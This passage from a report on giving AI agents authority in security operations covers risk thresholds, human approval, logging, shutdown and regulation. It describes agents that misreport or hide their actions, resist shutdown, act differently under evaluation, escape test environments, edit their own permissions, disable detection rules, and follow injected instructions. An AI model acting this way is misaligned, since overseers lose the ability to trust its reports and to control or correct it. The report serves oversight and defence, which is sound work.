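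A company can turn such a ranking into the simple procedure described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). Software blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a low-risk list and sends the rest to a person. A SOC might forbid deleting audit logs and allow ending a session. Any action nobody thought to list would go to a person, which is a sensible default.

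### When acting is worth the risk

Deciding which actions belong on the low-risk list means weighing the harm of a mistaken action against the harm of a missed attack. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the textbook rule for this. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C the harm done by a mistaken action, and L the loss that the action prevents if the attack is real.

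Acting on the alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the action is wrongful with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

The threshold can be well below 50%. In Elkan's example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

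Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. Such a low share is plausible, since *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Suppose also that an agent flags 95% of the real attacks, or 9.5 on average, and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or about 100. Only about 8.7% of its flags are then correct, even though both error rates look low.

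Suppose also that isolating the affected machine during a real attack prevents a loss of $38,000:

| Action | Cost if wrongful (C) | Threshold | Worth doing at 8.7%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $2,000 | 5% | Yes |
| Isolate a key server | $342,000 | 90% | No |

If every flag concerned a laptop, isolating them all would prevent $361,000 in losses and cause about $200,000 in disruption. If every flag concerned a key server, the disruption would cost about $34 million.

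To reach the 90% threshold while still catching 95% of attacks, the agent could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 harmless alerts. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 80 false alarms in Jajodia and colleagues' test, but 80 is far too few to show that an agent's error rate is that low. To be reasonably sure, a SOC would need to see the agent handle roughly 28,000 harmless alerts without a mistake.

The result for the laptop is also sensitive to how many alerts are real. If only 5 of the 10,000 were real, about 4.5% of the agent's flags would be correct, and automatic isolation would no longer be worthwhile.

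### What the rule assumes

The rule requires an accurate p for each alert, and a model's stated confidence may not be accurate. Canale fine-tuned a small model to triage alerts, and the model's stated confidence was 90% for every answer, including those that dismissed real attacks. A SOC can calibrate such scores against past cases so that about 30% of the alerts scored at 30% turn out to be real.

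*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the same rule to the choice between closing an alert and passing it on for investigation. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an alert should be passed on when the probability of an attack is above 9.1%. In the paper's simulation, using uncalibrated scores and passing on only alerts that scored above 70% increased the number of missed attacks.

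The company also has to estimate C and L, and L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If the attacker is using the accountant's password from another computer, isolating the accountant's laptop prevents no loss, so L is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. Isolation then isn't worthwhile, however certain the agent is that the attack is real.

Adding up the costs of individual actions can also underestimate the damage. Wrongly isolating one laptop might cost $2,000, but isolating 500 at once because of the same mistake could stop the business and cost far more than the $1 million total. An attacker might also plant evidence to make the agent overestimate p and isolate healthy machines. A cap on the number of actions would help in both cases.

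An action that passes the threshold may still be worth delaying briefly for approval, because the rule compares acting only with doing nothing and leaves out the option of asking someone. Suppose that a review costs $50 of an analyst's time and that the analyst always decides correctly. In the laptop example, isolating at once has an expected cost of about $1,830 in wrongful disruption. Asking first has an expected cost of $50 plus 8.7% of the damage a real attacker would do during the wait. Asking is therefore cheaper if that damage would be less than about $20,500, just over half of the $38,000 at stake.

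The same reasoning supports requiring human approval for nearly all policy changes. Stricter sign-in rules can usually wait until morning for a reviewer, and a mistaken rule could leave a security gap for months. The main exception is a fix for a weakness that attackers are already exploiting.

### Speed and judgement

People who favour automatic action argue that waiting has become too harmful. Kohgadai describes slow teams as "defending at human speed against machine-speed offense". In the survey for Prophet Security, the average alert took more than two hours to be noticed and fully investigated. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. Both companies sell products that promise faster responses, so they benefit from this comparison. Torq reports that 97% of security leaders are confident that AI can handle triage but only 35% use it there.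 It argues that teams need automation tools with adjustable limits on autonomy, which it sells.

Some practitioners also favor acting quickly. An analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) considered acting late riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another interviewee, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to sign-ins from two distant places. Other interviewees considered automated response too risky.

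The main argument for human judgement is that analysts know context that security tools often lack. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, list what analysts consider before acting, including which systems the business depends on, who its users are, what regulators require and the political situation. They propose treating the agent as an apprentice that learns this context from analysts over time.

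A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft, and the model had no information showing that the company had scheduled them. If it had been allowed to block the transfers, it could have left the company without recent backups.

In *From Promise to Peril*, Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) also recommend keeping people involved, because they found language models brittle in high-stakes work that depends on context. They work mainly at public research institutes in Australia and Britain and don't have a SOC product to sell. Their paper is from June 2025, so its criticisms of models' reasoning may be out of date, but a stronger model would still need to be told about the backups.

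Canale measured the trade-off in a simulation published in November 2026, which applied different response policies to a model's verdicts on 73 attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, the model isolated the affected machine or account when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it classified as harmless and sent the rest to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts when confident |
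|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 wrongful |

Automatic response was about three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks, probably mainly because the model could also close alerts and dismissed some real attacks. A SOC could let an agent isolate laptops immediately but send every alert it wants to close to an analyst. This might keep much of the speed while missing fewer attacks, though analysts would have more alerts to review. Canale's comparison didn't include such a policy.

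The model was right in 14 of its 16 daily actions, or 87.5%. That is well above the illustrative threshold for a laptop but below the one for a key server. The model would probably be right less often on a real network, because the simulation put dozens of attacks into two days at a company of 200 people, and a larger share of actions will be wrong when attacks are rarer.

### How teams review AI decisions

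Kohgadai's survey is the original source of two widely repeated figures, that 57% of teams review every AI verdict and that 30% automate low-risk actions. Both figures appear to cover only teams already running AI, and the 30% excludes another 13% that automate both low- and medium-risk actions.

Teams could report more than one way of checking the AI's verdicts. Forty percent had senior analysts review a sample, 32% tested the AI on cases with known answers or on simulated attacks, 19% relied on the vendor's own accuracy figures, and 5% had no formal process.

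Other surveys also suggest that most teams keep a person involved. In *Chapter 3* of a survey report by Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, 70% of respondents let AI act with human approval, 14% let it take some repair actions independently and 13% used it only for recommendations. *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, by the automation vendor Swimlane, puts adoption of automated incident response at 39%. The differences between these figures don't show a trend, because the surveys asked different people different questions.

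People also disagree about how much protection a reviewer adds. In a survey reported by CIO Dive, 52% considered human analysts the most effective last line of defence in a SOC that uses AI, while 44% chose AI on its own. None of these surveys measured how carefully reviewers worked. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* warns that AI produces confident, well-formatted answers that analysts may not challenge.

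For a study published in August 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each participant listed possible uses of language models, drew an ideal workflow and rated five risks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, ahead of invented facts and leaked data.

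A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The interviews identified seven human causes of over-reliance:

- Analysts with less expertise trust suggestions more readily.
- Constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance.
- Time pressure makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut.
- Tired or burnt-out analysts have less energy for checking.
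- A wrong explanation can still sound logical.
- Analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with AI.

One SOC manager described how human review might lapse. The model works well for a while, so people "skip the review, because it's easier", and then skip it again. Eventually the model makes decisions that nobody formally delegated to it.

Some interviewees believed that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought models were most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the people models help most are the least able to check them. Most interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never learn about a missed attack. This makes sense for triage, but an agent that also isolates machines would disrupt work by acting on those false alarms.

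The study recorded opinions and didn't measure behaviour. Its participants were mostly from Western Europe and had volunteered to talk about language models. The researchers had also put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. Some interviews took place in early 2025, when models were much weaker.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. A randomised trial at Microsoft tested for both errors in security work.

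*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 reported emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and the control group worked without AI. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so the researchers added errors by changing some of its verdicts and explanations. Participants earned more for accurate and fast work, and those who saw the verdicts knew roughly how often the agent was right.

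| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With the verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "harmless" | Missed the phishing email | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly "harmless" | Cleared the email | 86% | 65% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. But following the agent was reasonable, since its "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time and helped analysts clear more harmless emails. The agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect.

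Bono concludes that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny and that having them review "harmless" ones has little benefit. Microsoft's product automatically closes emails with a "harmless" verdict. The trial also supports having analysts review these emails, because those who saw wrong "harmless" verdicts still caught 54% of those attacks, and automatic closing would have caught none. Whether catching them justifies the extra work depends on how many emails analysts would have to read.

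The result for "malicious" verdicts is not very reassuring about approval gates either. Analysts also judged about half of the agent's false alarms to be malicious, whether or not they saw its verdict. If the agent had been asking to disable accounts, human approval would have stopped only about half of these mistakes. However, the trial included only five such emails, and the researchers had chosen explanations that did not obviously conflict with the emails' contents.

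In other fields, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and many of the other studies used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. But Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work for performance-related pay, so expertise and incentives don't always prevent automation bias.

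Training approvers or selecting them carefully may make them less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The comparison can't separate the effect of their training from the effect of how the academy selects its students.

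The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen with a large "approve" button and a long form for rejections would probably make reviewers less likely to reject an agent's mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests make careful review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful reader might have missed the danger.

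A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

Reviewers can become less careful as an agent becomes more accurate. If 99 of every 100 requests should be approved, a reviewer who approves everything will rarely be wrong and may stop looking for the exception. The company benefits from fewer mistakes, but the reviewer becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

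Approving an agent's whole plan at once, instead of each action, reduces the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that do this. Whole-plan approval suits a planned policy change better than an investigation, in which each result can change the next step. For an investigation, a security operations center (SOC) could set limits when it approves the work and require separate approval for any action outside them.

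Removing unnecessary approval requests may help more than asking reviewers to concentrate harder. If an agent can safely end sessions and isolate ordinary laptops without approval, within a daily limit, its reviewers have more time to examine proposed changes to servers and firewall rules.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if an earlier step made it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Manipulative text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the request looks normal. Similarly, a security agent could add an outsider's account to the night-shift group and, an hour later, ask to exempt that group from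 a sign-in rule.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
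| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. With each of those two screens, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid volunteers, not SOC staff, so trained analysts might do better. But half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewers at work would see far fewer of these and might be less alert. The screen also showed the combined effects correctly, whereas the software meant to detect them found only 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

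Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the user's original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect with earlier steps and linking each claim to evidence. They also recommend showing where evidence is missing. For security agents, the mistakes described in earlier sections suggest what this should include:

| What to show | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact account, its owner and their job | The agent has picked the wrong Sam Taylor |
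| What the machine does, who depends on it and the date of that record | A "test" server now runs payroll |
| The original log entries, marked to show which parts an outsider could have written | A cover story makes an attack look like maintenance |
| Searches that failed or were incomplete | The agent treats a timed-out search as proof that nobody uses a server |
| Earlier changes that affect the same control | One more exemption would be the 250th this year |
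| How to undo the action and how long that would take | An apparently minor change needs a visit to every computer |

The reviewer also needs to know what will happen if nobody answers an approval request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause. Pausing is right for a firewall change, but overnight it could give an attacker several hours. A SOC could let the agent isolate a laptop if nobody answers within five minutes, but cancel an unanswered request to isolate a key server and call someone.

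An agent's explanation can be persuasive but wrong, so it is not enough for the person deciding whether to approve an action. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A direct link to the file store's download log may therefore help more than further reasoning from the agent.

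The same research found that people rely less on AI if they decide before seeing its answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimates from tissue samples before seeing AI advice. They still abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and they corrected 29 mistakes after correct advice. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Deciding first takes longer, so a SOC might reserve it for actions such as isolating a key server.

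A company can also test whether its reviewers check proposals carefully before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, which software stops before it can take effect. For example, the proposal might name a healthy laptop instead of the infected one. If reviewers approve nearly everything almost immediately, the paper's framework assigns the agent a higher autonomy level, even if its settings require approval for every action.

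## Monitoring, shutdown, reversal and responsibility

After a person approves an agent's action, the company still has to find out what the agent did. It may also have to stop the agent partway through a task and restore the controls to their previous settings. If a change does harm, someone has to take responsibility for it.

### What to record

Running an agent again won't reliably show why it acted as it did, because identical prompts can lead to different actions. Software therefore has to save the evidence while the agent works. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend logging prompts, tool calls, use of memory, reasoning, decisions and actions, along with any change to an agent's identity or permissions. For an agent that changes security controls, a useful record might contain the following:

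| What to record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The alerts, log entries and messages the agent read | Whether an attacker's text misled it |
| The model version, standing instructions and permissions | Whether an update or a new setting changed its behaviour |
| Each search and its result | Whether the agent mistook a failed search for an empty one |
| Messages between agents | Where an important detail disappeared |
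| The proposal, the automatic checks and what the approver saw | Who allowed the change, and on what information |
| The control's settings before and after the change | What to restore |

A complete record can be too long to use. The agencies note that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important information hard to find. A SOC could save each piece of evidence once and link to it from the record. It should also restrict who can read the record, because it may contain stolen passwords or a list of unprotected accounts.

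An agent that can write to its own logs could erase the evidence of a mistake. This is harder to rule out in a SOC, where maintaining the SIEM may be part of the agent's job. If the agent shortens how long the SIEM keeps records, perhaps to save money, it could delete its own history without anyone intending it. A company can prevent this by having the gateway in front of the agent's tools log the agent's actions to storage that the agent can't reach.

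### Comparing reports with events

An agent may report its own work incorrectly, for example by assuming that a command succeeded or leaving out a step. The agencies add that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they could do, and that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

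Suppose the agent handling the accountant's stolen password reports that it has disabled the account and stopped the theft. The identity system's log confirms the first claim, but the file store's log shows 300 more downloads. The identity log also shows that the agent exempted another employee from a sign-in policy, which its report doesn't mention. A monitor that checked only the agent's claims would catch the false one but miss the exemption. To catch both, it also has to list every change the systems logged under the agent's identity and check that the report includes each one.

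Ordinary software can do this comparison, so a cover story that misled the agent can't also mislead the monitor. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check one another, which might catch errors of interpretation that a list of commands can't reveal. But the same cover story may well mislead two copies of the same model, and mutual review didn't reliably help the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

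Agents can also work faster than people can watch them, so the agencies recommend software that raises an alert or pauses the agent when its behaviour departs from the usual pattern. An attacker could try to trigger a pause by provoking odd behaviour, so that the SOC loses its agent during the attack. When the software pauses an agent, it should therefore alert a person and hand urgent work to ordinary playbooks.

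### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The agencies recommend giving a new agent little access and autonomy, then extending or withdrawing both as evidence accumulates. They don't specify how much evidence is enough. An agent that gets 1% of its actions wrong has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a mistake, so a run of 300 without one is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

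The model in Canale's simulation took 16 automatic actions a day. At that rate, an agent would reach 300 in under three weeks. If the same SOC isolates a key server only twice a month, 300 isolations would take twelve and a half years. An agent can realistically build a long enough record to justify letting it isolate laptops on its own, but its record on live systems will probably never be long enough to justify this for rare, disruptive actions. Tests on a copy of the network can supply some of the missing evidence, but the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

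A model update also weakens the evidence, because the 300 actions came from the old model. A SOC that installs a new model should require approvals again until it has a record of that model's actions.

A single mistake isn't always a reason to withdraw an agent's permission. If a SOC let an agent isolate laptops expecting one isolation in ten to be wrong, one mistake is no surprise. If five in twenty are wrong, the SOC should go back to approving each isolation, because an agent with the expected error rate would make that many mistakes or more only about 4% of the time. An agent's attempts to get round a restriction call for a stricter response, since the company relies on its restrictions to keep ordinary mistakes small.

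Failed attempts are also informative. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the term "control incident" for a case where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. If a verifier blocks an agent's attempt to edit its own permissions, no harm follows, but the SOC still learns something important about the agent.

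The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, because NIST, NSA and CISA count those as instructed. An agent that broke a rule on its own may need fewer permissions, while one that followed planted text may mainly need better protection from such text. A SOC can't tell the two cases apart unless it has kept a record of what the agent read.

### Stopping an agent in mid-task

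The same practices call for mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test very capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Telling the model to stop is unreliable because it might misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it.

The quickest way to stop an agent is usually to block its tool calls at the gateway. The company should then revoke the agent's credentials, but this can take effect slowly. If the agent used the same kind of access tokens that let the attacker keep downloading the accountant's files, it too could keep its access for up to an hour. The company also has to know which credentials exist. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to list them beforehand, including service accounts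 and tokens that pass an agent's authority to other programs. Saul also advises them to decide what they can isolate without breaking production and to assess the consequences of doing nothing. In Saul's experience, teams that respond well have done this work before an incident.

Work that the agent has handed over can continue after the agent stops. A playbook may still be running, a scheduled job may start later, and another agent may be acting on the stopped agent's instructions. The six agencies recommend that any delegation between agents have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted what. An analyst can use that chain to find and stop the other agents. Shutting down the agent's program can also destroy its working context, so software should save a copy first if it can do so within seconds.

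The SOC then has to deal with half-finished changes, and the right choice depends on the change:

- **A response to a real attack.** The agent disabled the accountant's account but hadn't yet revoked the refresh tokens. A person should finish the job, because undoing it would let the attacker back in.
- **A firewall edit.** The agent deleted an old rule and hadn't added its replacement. A person should probably restore the old rule, since the gap may expose a database or block legitimate traffic.
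- **A gradual rollout.** A new sign-in policy has reached two groups of five. Pausing is reasonable if both groups can still work.

An analyst can make these choices quickly only if the agent's software recorded each planned step before starting it and marked it when finished. The software could also avoid some of the problem by adding a new firewall rule before deleting the old one, or by applying both edits together if the firewall allows it.

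### Restoring the last good configuration

Reversing one recent change is fairly simple, but an agent may have made hundreds before anyone notices a problem. Restoring all of a company's settings from a copy saved before the first bad change would also undo every change people have made to them since, including any emergency block on a real attacker. It could also reopen an account that the agent was right to disable.

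Reversing only the agent's harmful changes, using the log to find them, is usually safer. This is possible only if the agent has its own identity and the log contains the old settings. Even then, later changes may depend on the ones being reversed. If an administrator built a new sign-in policy around a group that the agent created, deleting the group could break the policy.

Choosing the last good configuration also requires knowing when the problem began. The company in Kurtz's account discovered by accident that an agent had rewritten its security policy, so the latest backup could easily have contained the rewritten version. A company should keep several older copies where the agent cannot access them, and compare them before restoring one.

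The agent needs restoring too. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one with known behaviour. If the agent saved a false note that a server's alerts are harmless, restoring an earlier model won't remove the note. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. In a SOC, that could mean repeating the original case in a test environment to see whether the new restriction works.

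### Keeping people able to run the controls

A company will find it hard to stop an agent if nobody remembers how to do its job. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 assessment by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists 16 policy options. One is to maintain staff skills in current security practices. Another is to have rule-based tools or manual procedures that can take over critical security functions if an AI system fails or becomes unavailable.

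Interviewees described the same risk to Thurner and colleagues, saying that constant use of AI weakens analysts' ability to check its work. A SOC could counter this by running one shift a month without the agent. Analysts would isolate a test machine, edit a firewall rule and restore a sign-in policy by hand, using an emergency account that the agent can't change. The exercise would also show how many alerts the team can handle alone. If it can handle only a tenth of the usual number, the company needs to decide in advance which alerts it would ignore.

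### The six agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) on 1 May. All six belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of their five countries. They divide the risks of AI agents into five categories, which apply to security agents as follows:

| Category | What can go wrong | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
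| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone impersonates it | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains the agent's power to edit sign-in policies |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the agent up insecurely | The system checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps a right it has lost |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal harmfully, deceives people or follows an attacker | It switches off detection rules to shrink the backlog |
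| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools | One agent's failed search leads another to shut down a server |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Two agents' changes together lock out the night shift, and neither log explains why |

The agencies also recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An agent deceived by a cover story would probably also misjudge the risk of acting on it, so it might not request approval when approval was most needed. For the rule to work, software must classify the actual command, not the agent's description of it. Otherwise, an agent could avoid approval by calling a firewall change "routine maintenance".

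The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-risk actions, and from a person as well for high-risk ones. The agents may all miss the same problem, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would exclude most jobs in a SOC, since even a read-only agent handles sensitive data. Yet the same document gives detailed advice, such as issuing credentials only when needed, for agents that take privileged and high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further than they recommend. They say their caution should apply until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

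### Whether the July statement fits

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more hopeful, stating that AI agents have "the potential to become a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". The agency made the statement after a test in which OpenAI's models had gone beyond their intended environment and accessed Hugging Face's systems, and it encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security.

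The two positions are compatible if low-risk work is the first stage of adoption. In July the directorate advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope later. It also referred readers to the May guidance, so it wasn't withdrawing it. The phrase "potential to become" describes what agents might do for defenders in future.

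The May guidance and the July statement are harder to reconcile when the task is changing a security control. A defender gains most from an agent that can act within minutes, but such an agent needs the kind of access the May guidance advises against. The July statement permits expansion as "confidence and assurance measures mature", but doesn't specify a test that an agent should pass first. A SOC manager deciding whether to let an agent isolate laptops today could find support for either choice.

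The most sensible reading depends on the action. Summarising alerts and proposing changes fit both documents reasonably well, provided the company protects the data. Isolating an ordinary laptop goes beyond the literal advice from May but could be a suitable next stage, because a person can reverse it quickly. Both documents support human approval for lasting changes to firewall or sign-in rules, so the agent can help defenders do more by drafting and testing these changes, but not by making them without approval.

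GAO's policy options include two similar measures. One would require human authorisation for consequential security actions that AI initiates. The other would restrict autonomous, unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified. Certification would be difficult at present because, according to GAO, there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's defensive abilities.

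### Who answers for a harmful change

Three parties usually have some control over what an agent does: the operator, which is the company that uses it, the vendor that sells it, and the model provider that supplies its language model. The six agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and assign responsibility for errors, but they don't say how to divide responsibility among the three.

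Suppose an agent proposes a stricter sign-in policy, an administrator approves it and the warehouse staff can't work the next day. If the agent relied on an outdated staff list, or the administrator ignored a clear warning, the operator could most easily have prevented the harm. If the vendor's software applied the policy to the wrong group, the vendor is the obvious party to blame. If the model stopped applying exceptions after an update, the model provider shares responsibility with whoever installed the update without testing it.

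In practice, the operator will usually have to answer for the harm first, because it chose the agent's permissions and its employees and customers suffer the disruption. It can recover losses from the vendor only as far as its contract and the law allow, so before buying it should negotiate terms such as notice of model updates, access to the agent's logs and help with investigations. Without the logs, the operator may be unable to prove that the vendor's software caused the harm.

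Chismon, the NCSC official, argued that a human must answer for each defensive action. Within the operator, the right person isn't always the analyst who clicked "approve". If a manager gave that analyst 200 requests a shift and a screen that hid the affected users, the manager should answer for the result too.

### American standards

Standards could eventually make these duties more specific, but most of the American work on them is unfinished. NIST's recent documents use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to do so.

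NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* project aims to adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI. It plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. By 20 October it had published an outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications.

A separate document, the Cyber AI Profile, covers using AI in cyber defence, protecting AI systems and defending against AI-enabled attacks. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. It was still a draft in August, according to Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against those attacks, with comments due by 18 December.

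NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative deals more directly with oversight. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the initiative would examine how agents prove their identity and how organisations limit agents' permissions and log and audit their activity. A company buying an agent now can use the drafts as a checklist, but NIST has not yet finished a standard for security agents that the company could ask a vendor to meet.

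### Industrial systems and the EU AI Act

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, so isolating a computer in a power station could leave operators unable to see a dangerous rise in pressure. The six agencies' guidance has no separate rules for these systems and refers readers to CISA's principles for using AI in them.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A security agent on an ordinary office network wouldn't normally meet that description.

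Draft guidelines from the European Commission distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the critical infrastructure category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for attacks, alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

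An agent that could isolate computers on the grid's control network would differ from that example in both respects. Its purpose would still be cybersecurity, but a mistake could interfere with the grid. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component still counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The second criterion could cover such an agent whatever its purpose.

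Other parts of the draft guidelines support the same conclusion. McCann FitzGerald reports that controlling or supervising a system with a safety function also counts as a safety function, and Arthur Cox reports that the guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An infrastructure operator therefore shouldn't assume that the cybersecurity exclusion applies to an agent with write access to control systems.

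The answer could still change, because the Commission still calls the guidelines a draft on its page. The consultation on them ran until 23 June. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't strictly binding, though they are likely to influence regulators. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

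Once those duties apply, an operator that changes how it uses an agent could take on the vendor's obligations. Suppose a water company buys an agent for its office network and then connects it to the pumps. If this makes the agent high-risk, the company can become its legal provider. The original vendor must then give the company technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not make the product high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with its model supplier setting out what information and technical access it will receive. An exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models, so using a downloadable model wouldn't avoid the requirement.
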